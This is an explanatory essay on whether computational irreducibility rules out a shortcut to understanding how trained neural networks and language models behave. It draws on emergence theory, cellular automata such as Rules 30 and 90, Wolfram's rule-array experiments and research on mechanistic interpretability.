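# Producing meaning without understanding it: is there a shortcut to understanding emergent behaviour in AI systems?

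## Building a system that produces meaning without understanding it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When someone types a question, it writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. The answer is usually grammatical and relevant, and often correct. The program runs an artificial neural network, which is a long series of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations on numbers that stand for words. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all its numbers and repeat every calculation, but nobody can yet explain, in general, how the arithmetic produces a meaningful answer.

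Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2023 that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but "we don't understand why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviors we see". In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) quotes this remark and calls the situation "creation without understanding", while granting that the phrase exaggerates a little, since people did set out to build such systems. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the researchers' position to that of a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly and can move each atom at will. Most sciences have to work to discover the low-level facts, but people studying these networks have had them from the start and still lack understanding. The dispute is over whether any method that takes less computation than running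 the network could supply it.

### What is inside a language model

A network's parameters are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. A large model has billions of parameters, sometimes trillions, and no engineer knows how to choose good values in advance, so engineers begin with random ones. They give the network a stretch of text and have it predict the next word, then a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. Training repeats these steps trillions of times, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The engineers who start it have little control over the details of the resulting network.

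The model's weights stay fixed after training. When the model runs, software cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The attention layers copy information from earlier tokens into the current one, so the list for "bank" changes when "mud" and "fish" come before it. The layers in between work on the current token alone, for instance by adding facts that go with a name. At the top, the network turns the final list into a probability for every token that could come next. One such run from input to output is a forward pass. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes.

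The intermediate numbers, called activations, can be read off as easily as the weights but are about as hard to interpret. A single unit seldom stands for a nameable property, because a network can store more properties than it has units by using overlapping patterns of activity. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity, often spread over many units, that stand for some property of the input or output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the Golden Gate Bridge is mentioned, across languages, or shown in pictures.

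A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out an identifiable task. One of the simplest has two attention components. When "Michael Jordan" appears in a text, the earlier component marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". If "Michael" appears again, the later component finds the mark and raises the probability of "Jordan". The same pair completes a repeated string of random tokens just as well. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such parts and the causal steps between them.

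### Two questions about meaning

Whether the model understands what it writes and whether people understand the model are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

Philosophers disagree fundamentally about whether the model understands. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that its outputs have no literal meaning. On their view, whether "A bat is stuck in the window" concerns an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what the speaker intended. A model intends neither, so nothing settles which is meant, and readers supply a meaning as they might for a trail that an ant happened to leave in the sand. Beckmann and Queloz examine the model's internal mechanisms and distinguish three tiers of understanding: a feature that unites many descriptions of one thing, links between features that record how the world is, and a compact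 circuit that replaces memorised cases with a principle. They find evidence for each tier, alongside many shallow heuristics. The two papers conflict on at least one point of fact. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the model encodes "bat" identically whichever bat the text concerns. This is true of the list of numbers that a token starts with, but attention changes those numbers in later layers according to the context. Correcting this does not undermine their broader argument that any set of numbers admits many interpretations. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that the sentences are ordinary English with their ordinary meanings, and that this requires no mind or intention in the chatbot.

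Settling that argument would not settle whether people understand the model, which is the question from here on. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Spain and the model answers "Madrid". Whether or not the model's word refers to a city, people may still want to know how a series of multiplications produced it instead of "Lisbon". For this purpose, it is enough to say that a model produces meaning if it produces text that readers can take as true or false, relevant or irrelevant.

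### Growing a thing and explaining it

Engineers mostly understand what they build, because they could not have built it otherwise. The study of simulated societies offers a useful statement of where this stops holding. Joshua Epstein investigated settlement patterns, wealth distributions and similar phenomena by writing rules for individual simulated people, running them, and seeing whether the large-scale pattern appeared. *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 1999) turned this method into a motto, and *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 2005) gave its short form: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." Explaining a pattern requires showing how a population could reach it, not only proving that the pattern would be stable once it existed.

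If Gx means "someone has grown x" and Ex means "someone has explained x", the maxim is ¬Gx → ¬Ex for every x, which makes growing necessary for explaining. Its converse is equivalent to Gx → Ex, which would make growing sufficient, and Epstein rejects it. One of the simulations concerned the Anasazi, who farmed a valley in what is now Arizona until about 1300. If the simulated households reached the historical settlement pattern by stumbling around backwards in blindfolds, they would have generated the pattern, but nobody would accept this as the reason for it. The 1999 paper also describes a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern, but not in the order a real one grows. It draws the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a chunk of root.

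The converse also fails for trained networks, but for a different reason. The blindfolded Anasazi are a wrong account of something outside the computer. A network's weights can hardly be a wrong account of the network, since they largely are the network, and running them reproduces its behaviour. Epstein points out that every run of a program is a strict deduction of its result. By that reasoning, a forward pass is a proof that this prompt, with these weights, yields these probabilities. The proof is correct, but for a large model it is billions of steps long. Bedau (1997) had already warned in *Weak Emergence* that derivations by simulation can be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to survey. So the people who grow a network have a complete derivation of its behaviour, but it does little to help them understand that behaviour.

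They are also worse placed than the builder of a simulated society, who writes the rules by hand and can read them. Epstein suggested that a machine could search for the rules instead, by scoring each candidate on how close its pattern comes to the target and using a genetic algorithm to breed better ones. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) turns this into a method that starts from the target and evolves simulated people who produce it. Training a network is similar, but the evolved rules are at least combinations of components that the researcher chose, while training returns a very long list of numbers.

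### Weak and strong emergence

A whole's behaviour is called emergent when it is not evident from the parts taken singly. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) distinguishes two quite different senses of the word. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if no one could deduce the truths about it from the truths about the lower level, even in principle; Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if the truths about it are unexpected given the lower-level principles but still follow from them.

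The standard example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. The rule contains nothing about movement, but one arrangement of five live cells, the glider, travels diagonally across the grid at one cell every four steps. This movement follows from the rule and the starting position.

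The dispute about neural networks concerns weak emergence, so no one in it needs to posit a new law of nature. A network with fixed weights is a deterministic function, and the randomness in a chatbot's replies comes mainly from how the software samples tokens. Chalmers lists networks of this general sort among the cases where high-level behaviour can be deduced, "perhaps with great difficulty". Havlík uses stronger language, saying that a model's abilities are not reducible to the behaviour of its individual neurons, but also accepts that the network is deterministic.

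Chalmers and Bedau disagree about what makes emergent behaviour hard to derive. For Chalmers, emergence depends partly on the observer, since a property counts as emergent when it interests someone who would find it hard to derive. Bedau's definition leaves the observer out. For him, a large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the small-scale rules and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, even for a calculator of unlimited speed. If the difficulty of deriving a language model's behaviour lies with the observer, better concepts might remove it. If it lies in the model itself, they cannot, and the model is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method reaches the outcome in substantially fewer steps than the process itself.

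### Three kinds of shortcut

"Shortcut" is ambiguous too, and people who deny that there is one may not be denying what their opponents assert.

A shortcut in steps is a way to learn what a system does with less computation than running it. For example, we can find the weekday 1,000 days after a Monday without counting through each day. Dividing 1,000 by seven leaves a remainder of six, and six days after a Monday is a Sunday.

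A shortcut in length is a description much shorter than the system's full specification. For example, a knitting pattern that gives four rows and an instruction to repeat them sixty times describes a scarf of several thousand stitches. The knitter still has to make every stitch, so a description can be much shorter without saving any steps. Similarly, the Game of Life's rule fits in a sentence, but its consequences can take a very long run to discover. A short description doesn't guarantee insight either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who tie understanding closely to compression, observe that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

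A shortcut in search is a way to find an explanation without trying a vast number of candidates. A bicycle lock with four numbered wheels has 10,000 settings, but someone who can feel each wheel catch needs at most forty tries. The combination is short and takes a second to check, so the only hard part is finding it. Similarly, a network might have a short, fast, accurate explanation that nobody will ever find.

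### What a shortcut would be for

People may want an account of a network so they can predict what it will do with a new input, explain why it does it, or control it. Achieving one of these goals does not ensure the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a predictor that gives no reasons to an oracle, which people may trust because of its record while learning nothing about the subject. Meteorologists, by contrast, can explain thunderstorms without being able to predict where one will occur next month.

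Researchers can control a model's behaviour without understanding how the model produces it. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when researchers at Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The intervention worked even though no one had traced how the rest of the network turns that feature into sentences. Such interventions can also mislead: Quanta Magazine reports that even with strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, researchers can sometimes change the model's information about that concept by altering a different part.

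Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation of a network to match its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. By the same standard, the fern drawn from the tip would not explain how a real fern grows, because the drawing steps don't match the plant's growth.

There are four competing views on how far people can hope to find a shortcut to understanding a network's behaviour. The most pessimistic is that there is no shortcut because the behaviour is emergent in Bedau's sense, meaning that the only way to know it is to run the network or do equivalent work. If this is right, interpretability could collect facts about particular runs, but it could not provide a general account that makes running the network unnecessary.

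Others expect higher-level laws, like those that let engineers work with the pressure and temperature of a gas and ignore its molecules. A few large-scale quantities would follow simple regularities, which people could use while knowing almost nothing about individual weights.

Those who favour reverse engineering think that training leaves compact mechanisms inside the network, which people can find, test and read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise, and they accept that reverse engineering is intractable if the conjecture is false.

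The remaining view is that useful explanations exist, and may take much less computation than running the network, but only algorithms can use them. A program would take in the explanation and estimate what the network will do, without anyone having to follow the reasoning.

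## Emergent behaviour that can be known only by running the system

Philip Anderson's 1972 article "More Is Different" gave the pessimistic view much of its early support. Anderson, a physicist, accepted that everything obeys a few fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could work out the rest of science from them. He also thought that each scale has its own laws, which people can discover by studying that scale directly, so the article supports the optimists about as much as the pessimists. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, made a stronger claim in papers of the 1980s and then in the book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He held that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict their behaviour in fewer steps than it takes to run them.

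Bedau built weak emergence on this idea. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) explains it with a pendulum and a pinball machine. An ideal pendulum's position at time t is A cos(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω its rate, so we can calculate it without following the earlier swings. Pinball has no such formula, so we can only learn where the ball will be by playing the game or simulating it. But pendulums had no formula either until someone invented trigonometry, and a future mathematician might find one for pinball. Bedau answers that the ball's path is computationally irreducible, so there is no formula to find. It is easier to see what irreducibility would require in systems with far simpler rules than pinball.

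### Rule 90 and its formula

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), with a rule for producing the next row. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell in the same position in the old row and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight outcomes as a binary number.

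| Old cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a new cell is black exactly when the old cells to its left and right differ. If the pattern starts with one black cell at position 0, black spreads diagonally down to both sides, and two black contributions that meet at the same cell cancel. A route from the first cell to position x at step t has t diagonal moves. If k of them go right and t − k go left, then x = 2k − t, so k = (t + x)/2. The number of such routes is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), which counts the ways to choose which k of the t moves go right. Because routes cancel in pairs, the cell is black exactly when C(t, (t + x)/2) is odd. If t + x is odd, no route reaches the cell and it is white.

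These coefficients are enormous for large t, but we only need to know whether they are odd. We can determine this with Lucas' theorem, which *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) also uses for a related automaton, Rule 180. With t and k written in binary, C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every place where k has a 1. For t = 5, which is 101 in binary, the values of k that meet this condition are 000, 001, 100 and 101, or 0, 1, 4 and 5. The coefficients for k = 0 to 5 are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1, and the odd ones are at those four values of k.

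At step 1,000,000, t is 11110100001001000000 in binary. For the cell at position 48,576, k is 524,288, or 1 followed by nineteen zeros in binary. The number t also has a 1 in that place, so the cell is black. Two cells to the right, k is 524,289, which ends in a 1 where t ends in a 0, so that cell is white. Each answer requires comparing 20 binary digits. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a count of roughly n² cell updates to reach row n by applying the rule, which is about a trillion here. The formula also shows that only 128 of the 2,000,001 cells that could be black by then are black, since t has seven 1s and k can include or omit each of them.

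### Rule 30 and the missing formula

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If p, q and r are the three old cells from left to right, the new cell is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Dropping the qr term gives Rule 150, which has formulas much like Rule 90's. For instance, the colour of the nth cell in the column next to Rule 150's centre depends only on whether n ends in an odd or even number of zeros in binary. Rule 30, started from one black cell, produces a pattern that has stripes on the left but looks random through the middle, and nobody has found a comparable formula for its centre column.

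*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell takes at least about n steps of computation. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from an amateur mathematics project.

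People have made most progress on repetition. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. In Rule 30, two neighbouring columns determine everything to their left, so if both repeated, everything to their left would repeat too, which contradicts the starting row. Her proof leaves open whether a single column can repeat. In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) proved that no column settles on one colour for ever, but nobody has ruled out a column that alternates between black and white.

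The evidence on the other questions comes mainly from long runs and failed attempts. In the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column, Wolfram counted 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white. He tried many statistical tests and found no significant departure from randomness. He also tried to train a neural network to find the nth cell with less work, without success. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple methods. The Rule 150 formula is equivalent to a machine that reads the digits of n from the right and has a handful of internal states. A machine of this kind for Rule 30's centre column would need at least 8,191 states.

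But long runs can mislead. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays the same colour for at least a million.

The question about computation is also weaker than it looks. Direct simulation takes about n² steps to find the nth cell, so a proof that at least n steps are needed would still allow a method that takes a million steps at n = 1,000,000 instead of a trillion. Wolfram expects such a proof to be possible, but he does not doubt that someone could find a method that uses fewer than n² steps, because most small patches of black and white never occur in the pattern. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) treats any method faster than n² as interesting.

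### A formal definition

"There is no shortcut" is hard to define exactly. The fastest way to produce any one row is to store it and print it, so the definition must concern a single program that produces row n for every n. The definition also cannot require every program to go through exactly the same rows as the automaton, because a program that computes a slightly altered version of each row and then corrects the last one is not taking a shortcut.

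Zwirn and Delahaye deal with both problems using Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. A simulator is a machine that takes a number n and computes row n, first producing rows 1 to n − 1 in order. Let T(n) be the running time of the fastest simulator, ignoring constant factors. An approximate simulator produces other data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order, and a fixed machine P can turn each rᵢ into row i in less time than T(n)/n, the fastest simulator's average time per row. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes all its rows is an approximate simulator.

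It follows that no machine can compute an irreducible automaton substantially faster than simulation. Suppose a machine M computes every row of such an automaton. By the definition, M produces the data rᵢ as it runs. If we apply P to each rᵢ as it appears, the combined machine writes out every row. It is therefore a true simulator and can't run in less than T(n). P adds little to the running time, so M can't be faster than T(n) by more than a constant factor.

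The 2011 version required P's running time to grow strictly more slowly than T(n)/n. No P can meet that requirement if T(n) is about n², because T(n)/n is then about n, and writing a row of up to 2n + 1 cells already takes about n steps. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) lets P take time proportional to the average time per row, and the theorem still holds. The paper also distinguishes strongly irreducible functions, which require the intermediate steps for every n, from irreducible ones, which require them for infinitely many n. The second category includes a function that is trivial for even n and irreducible for odd n.

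The definition concerns both the steps a computation goes through and its speed, and a method can meet one condition without meeting the other. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that computing the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995, Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them for binary digits, but as Wolfram points out, his method still takes at least about n steps.

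Nobody has proved that any function meets the definition, and *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) calls this an open mathematical problem. The 2011 list of candidates includes Rules 30 and 110. It also includes the powers of two, which are a poor choice because repeated squaring reaches 2ⁿ in about log n multiplications and skips nearly all the powers in between. For example, squaring 2¹⁰ gives 2²⁰ directly. With fast multiplication, this method takes far less time than writing out every power in turn.

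### Proof, assumption and conjecture

Some computations certainly have no shortcut that greatly reduces the number of steps. The time hierarchy theorem implies, for example, that a two-tape Turing machine can compute some functions in about n² log² n steps but not in about n². The standard proof constructs a function that differs from the output of every faster program on at least one input. Zwirn and Delahaye derive from the theorem that a universal machine, one that can run any program, can't be sped up in general by more than a small logarithmic factor. If it could, every program would run faster on it, including those that the theorem shows can't.

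The theorem does not help with Rule 30 started from one black cell. It guarantees that hard functions exist, but the functions in its proof are artificial, and it doesn't rule out methods that skip the intermediate results. Proving that a particular natural computation is slow is much harder. Wolfram notes that most known lower bounds of this sort are little more than the time needed to read the input, which for the nth cell of a column is only about log n steps.

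Matthew Cook proved that a specific automaton, Rule 110, is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting it is P-complete. A problem is in the class P if an ordinary computer can solve it in a time bounded by some fixed power of the input's size, and a P-complete problem is among the hardest in that class. If a very large number of processors working in parallel could predict Rule 110 almost instantly, they could do the same for every problem in P. The hardness of Rule 110 depends on this being impossible, which most complexity theorists assume. The result also concerns the hardest starting rows, not typical ones, and it would permit a smaller saving, such as about t^1.5 updates instead of t².

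Wolfram's claim that most complex natural systems are irreducible goes well beyond these results. It rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which on Tabatabaei Ghomi's reading includes the conjecture that every process is universal unless it settles into constant or repeating behaviour. As Wolfram himself notes, universality concerns what a system can do from some starting state, so even if the conjecture were true, it would not show how long a particular result takes from a particular start. Wolfram extended the thesis to machine learning in a 2024 essay.

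The main evidence for the conjecture is that people have looked for shortcuts in systems like Rule 30 and found none. How much this counts for depends on how often random-looking systems have turned out to have formulas. Rule 90 also looks random from a random starting row, but its contributions cancel in pairs, so each cell at step 1,000,000 depends on just 128 cells of the starting row and is black if an odd number of them are black. Researchers also keep finding formulas for other rules. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* gives one for Rule 180, and *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives one for Rule 22, which has product terms, as Rule 30 does. That paper leaves open whether Rule 30 can be compressed in the same way. Forty years of failure is decent evidence that Rule 30 has no easy formula, but much weaker evidence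 about weather, living cells or economies, where few people have searched as systematically.

### Does irreducibility make behaviour unpredictable?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even if someone proved a system irreducible, its irreducibility would not make it unpredictable in any useful sense, and so could not support Bedau's account of emergence. He considers several possible meanings of irreducibility.

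The claim that emergent behaviour can be known only by running the system might mean that the system is subject to the halting problem. No single program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. But a scientist doesn't need one method for all cases, and several that each covered a large class of inputs would be enough.

If irreducibility concerns speed, it is a claim about how running time grows as the number of simulated steps becomes very large. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is a colony of bacteria that doubles in every generation. To simulate n generations, one program adds the new bacteria individually, which takes about 2ⁿ additions, and another doubles a number n times. The doubling program is much faster in the long run, but a wasteful version of it is slower than individual addition until about generation ten. A theorem about growth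 rates therefore doesn't settle which program is faster for a particular run.

Or the difficulty might lie in finding an exact answer. Finding the shortest tour through a hundred towns is hard, but fast methods can find a fairly short one, which is enough for most purposes.

Prediction in science is a matter of degree. People call eclipses predictable even though no forecast of a real physical system is perfect. Weather forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and the worst possible score is 2. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.48 if they claim 60% confidence, and 0.66 if they claim 90%.

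Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that Bedau faces a dilemma. If emergence means that nobody can predict a system perfectly except by running it, then every physical system is emergent and the word doesn't distinguish some systems from others. If it means that nobody can predict the system well, then showing that a system is irreducible doesn't show that it is emergent.

The point about short runs is correct but minor. Zwirn and Delahaye ignore constant factors on purpose, because a Turing machine can always be redesigned to run faster by a constant factor. A method that needed half a trillion updates where simulation needs a trillion would also disappoint anyone hoping for a shortcut.

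The charge of triviality is convincing for pinball machines and organisms, but much less so for programs. Nobody can measure a pinball machine perfectly, but the starting row of an automaton is known exactly and every later cell is either black or white. A standard of perfect prediction can therefore separate automata, since Rule 90 meets it with 20 comparisons and Rule 30 may not meet it at all. Bedau could keep a strict definition for systems that are exactly specified, but he would then have little to say about the traffic jams and living things that made people interested in emergence.

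The other half of the dilemma is harder to escape. In his 2008 restatement, Bedau says that an accurate and complete derivation requires simulation, which leaves open the possibility that an inaccurate or incomplete one might not. He also suggested that emergence comes in degrees. Paul Hovda tried to measure the degree by the amount of simulation needed, but found that the answer might depend on the formal language used to describe the system and on what counts as one step. Philippe Huneman requires an emergent phenomenon to be irreducible in its details but regular at a larger scale. This fits many real cases better, but the regularity must then be discovered separately, since irreducibility concerns only the details.

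Zwirn's 2023 paper takes a more modest position, treating irreducibility as the objective part of emergence and surprise as the subjective part, which arises because people cannot follow thousands of steps in their heads. Beings who could run through those steps instantly would not be surprised by Rule 30, but they would still have to run through them. This is a reasonable account of what irreducibility would add, as long as readers do not take it to rule out every kind of forecast.

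### Predicting part of an irreducible process

Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem applies only to machines that compute every row in full and without error. It doesn't cover machines that only summarise each row, get only certain cells right, or get most cells right most of the time. Any of these might take little computation, even for an irreducible automaton. For instance, some automata that seem irreducible become predictable after coarse-graining.

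Rule 30 is partly predictable. The cells along its right edge are all black, and the diagonal just inside them alternates, so the cell one place in from the edge at step 1,000,000 is white. Diagonals further in also repeat, with periods that are powers of two. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* gives a representation for any fixed diagonal. Once someone has worked it out, finding the nth cell takes a number of steps that grows only with log n. The centre column is harder to predict because it crosses to a deeper diagonal at every step, and the periods get long. The 54th diagonal from the right edge repeats only after 4,194,304 rows.

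A system's statistics can be easy to work out even when its individual cells are hard to predict. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* proves that if a fair coin decides each cell of the starting row, every later cell of Rule 30 has exactly a 50% chance of being black. The proof takes a few lines and needs no simulation. But someone using it to predict a particular cell could only say "50%" every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.5.

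Sometimes one run makes later runs unnecessary. Langton's ant is a marker that moves over a grid of white squares, flipping the colour of each square it visits and turning one way on white and the other way on black. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then the ant starts repeating a pattern of 104 steps, which carries it in a straight line for ever. Nobody would have guessed this from the rule, but anyone who has watched a run can calculate where the ant will be after a billion steps.

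A question about large-scale behaviour can also be harder to answer than one about details. In the Game of Life, anyone can find the state of one cell after 1,000 steps by applying the rule 1,000 times. But no program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, even though the answer is only yes or no and doesn't include the position of any cell.

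## The no-shortcut argument applied to neural networks

Unlike Rule 30 and the Game of Life, neural networks are trained to do particular things. Extending the argument from automata to networks therefore requires a reason to think that training produces irreducible computations. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram looked for such a reason by training systems simple enough to draw.

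### Training a pattern to last 50 steps

An ordinary cellular automaton uses one rule everywhere. In Wolfram's rule arrays, each cell at each step uses one of two rules, and each choice of rule corresponds to a weight in a neural network. The first arrays combined Rules 4 and 146. Under Rule 4, a black cell stays black if both neighbours are white, and every other cell is white at the next step, so a lone black cell stays in place forever. Under Rule 146, a lone black cell disappears and its two neighbours turn black.

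Wolfram started with one black cell and set the task of making the pattern survive for exactly 50 steps. He trained the array by random mutation, using a program that switched the rule at one randomly chosen place, ran the array, and kept the change unless it made the result worse. This easily produced arrays that met the target. Some were simple, but most grew a complicated pattern that happened to die out at the right step.

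A simple solution is easy to construct. If every position uses Rule 4, the black cell stays put. Switching that cell's position to Rule 146 just after step 50 makes the cell disappear, and its neighbours stay white because they still follow Rule 4. Wolfram points out that using Rule 146 once, in the right place, is enough, but that mutation normally doesn't find this solution.

Other tasks gave similar results. After 50,000 mutations, an array came close to computing a simple numerical function, with the position of a black cell representing the number, and its workings again had no visible structure. Wolfram also used ordinary engineering to build an array that computes Rule 30's formula. Anyone with a diagram of the formula can follow how this array works, but it is considerably larger than the smallest arrays that do the same job, which look random.

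### The argument and its exception

Put in order, Wolfram's argument runs as follows.

1. Training keeps whatever gets the right results, and nothing in it favours computations that people can understand.
2. Programs whose behaviour is not obviously simple are mostly computationally irreducible.
3. Training therefore tends to pick out irreducible computations, even for simple tasks.
4. Nobody can find out what an irreducible computation will do except by running it or doing equivalent work.
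5. So nobody will find a general account, of a kind people can follow, of how trained networks do what they do.

Wolfram compares a trained network to a wall that someone built from whatever stones were lying around. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones happened to be available.

He also claims a trade-off between power and understandability. To guarantee in advance what a system will do, engineers have to make it computationally reducible, which prevents it from using the full power of computation. He thinks machine learning would probably lose its successes under this constraint.

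Wolfram holds, however, that every irreducible system has "pockets" of reducibility, which are regularities that people can predict. A gas has them, and so do large networks, whose errors fall along smooth curves during training. But these regularities may have little to do with what people want to know, so he doesn't expect machine learning to have a general science of the traditional mathematical kind.

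Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect the opposite, but the two sides are closer than this suggests, because the theory they have in mind would describe coarse averages and they accept that it should not try to describe everything. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further than Wolfram and claims that the valuable part of a language model's ability is identical to the part that nobody can explain. It still supports interpretability as a way to narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

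### Ecosystems, brains and markets

Wolfram's essay is about what happens inside a network. In 2022, AI safety researchers debated whether the argument extends to agents, which are AI systems that act in an environment and respond to what happens there.

Supporters of the extension compared agents to ecosystems. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position far in the future without following every orbit in between, but ecologists can't do the same for an invasive species, because organisms interact in too many ways and sometimes create conditions that nobody could have listed beforehand. Averaging also helps less than it does with a gas, whose vast number of similar molecules mix evenly. An ecosystem has fewer and more varied parts, and much depends on which ones are next to each other. By this reasoning, the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment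 is to run it there, and studying its internals offers no shortcut.

Their cautionary example was the Human Brain Project, a European programme costing over a billion dollars that aimed to simulate the brain from neurons up. Within about a year, hundreds of neuroscientists protested that this was premature, and the project never produced a faithful simulation of a human brain.

Supporters of the extension accepted some kinds of prediction. For example, biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females without knowing which genes are involved. If males become rare, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren, and the share of males returns to about half. But predictions this exact are uncommon and answer few questions. The supporters preferred to restrict what an AI system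 can do and to test it in isolation.

A similar argument has entered debates about law. In 2024, a group of US senators suggested that Congress consider requiring explanations from AI systems in high-risk uses. Critics replied that a neural network is an emergent order, a term from the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of markets. Prices in a market result from what people do, but nobody designs them. If networks are like this, developers may be unable to comply with a law that requires a complete explanation.

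This is a fair objection to demands for complete explanations, but most legal questions are narrower. Suppose a bank's network refuses someone a loan and the applicant suspects their postcode was the reason. The bank can change the postcode, run the network again and see whether the answer changes. This takes only two runs and doesn't require understanding the network. Finding out whether any applicant's postcode could ever affect the result is much harder.

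### Do rule arrays resemble trained networks?

The rule arrays had little need to generalise to cases outside their training. The 50-step task has only one starting row. In the numerical task, only rows with a single black cell stand for a number, and the training examples included all of them. An array could therefore succeed without finding any regularity that extends to new cases. A language model constantly receives prompts that were not in its training data, so memorising cases is not enough for it to do well.

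In one experiment that did require generalisation, Wolfram trained a stripped-down transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to continue a sequence of numbers. It continued a regular wave far beyond the training data, but failed on a more complicated curve. This suggests that success on new cases depends on regularity in the data, but it doesn't show that how the network captured the regularity was easy to follow.

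Wolfram's use of random mutation may matter less. Engineers normally use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights together. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes experiments by Chiang and colleagues in which networks generalised without gradient descent, even when the researchers drew random weights until a set fitted the training data. However, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) reports that Peleg and Hein found this random drawing worse than gradient descent, and that widening the networks improved results only with gradient descent.

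The kind of system being searched seems to matter more. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) studied untrained networks with random weights. Most of these networks compute fairly simple functions when they are built with some common components, such as units that output zero whenever their input is negative, but other components can make them favour complex functions. A random sample of networks is therefore not a random sample of all possible programs, and an array of automaton rules need not have the same bias.

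A network can compute a simple function in a complicated way. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by taking the position of each point and returning its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull. The Picbreeder network was fairly orderly, but the gradient descent network had split single regularities into disconnected pieces and mixed together things that should have been independent. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards one fixed target to produce the same disorder.

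These results support Wolfram's view of what training tends to find, at least in toy cases. They count against the trade-off, because the orderly network draws exactly the same skull and the array with one well-placed Rule 146 lasts exactly as long as the tangled ones. In both cases an understandable solution works just as well, but training didn't find it. The hand-built array for Rule 30 is better evidence that understandable solutions have a drawback, but the drawback is their larger size.

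Wolfram's own results also vary with the training method. On a similar task with a target of 30 steps, he tried every possible change at each stage and made the best one. From a uniform array, this method slowly reached a solution he calls "mechanical", but it got stuck on the numerical task.

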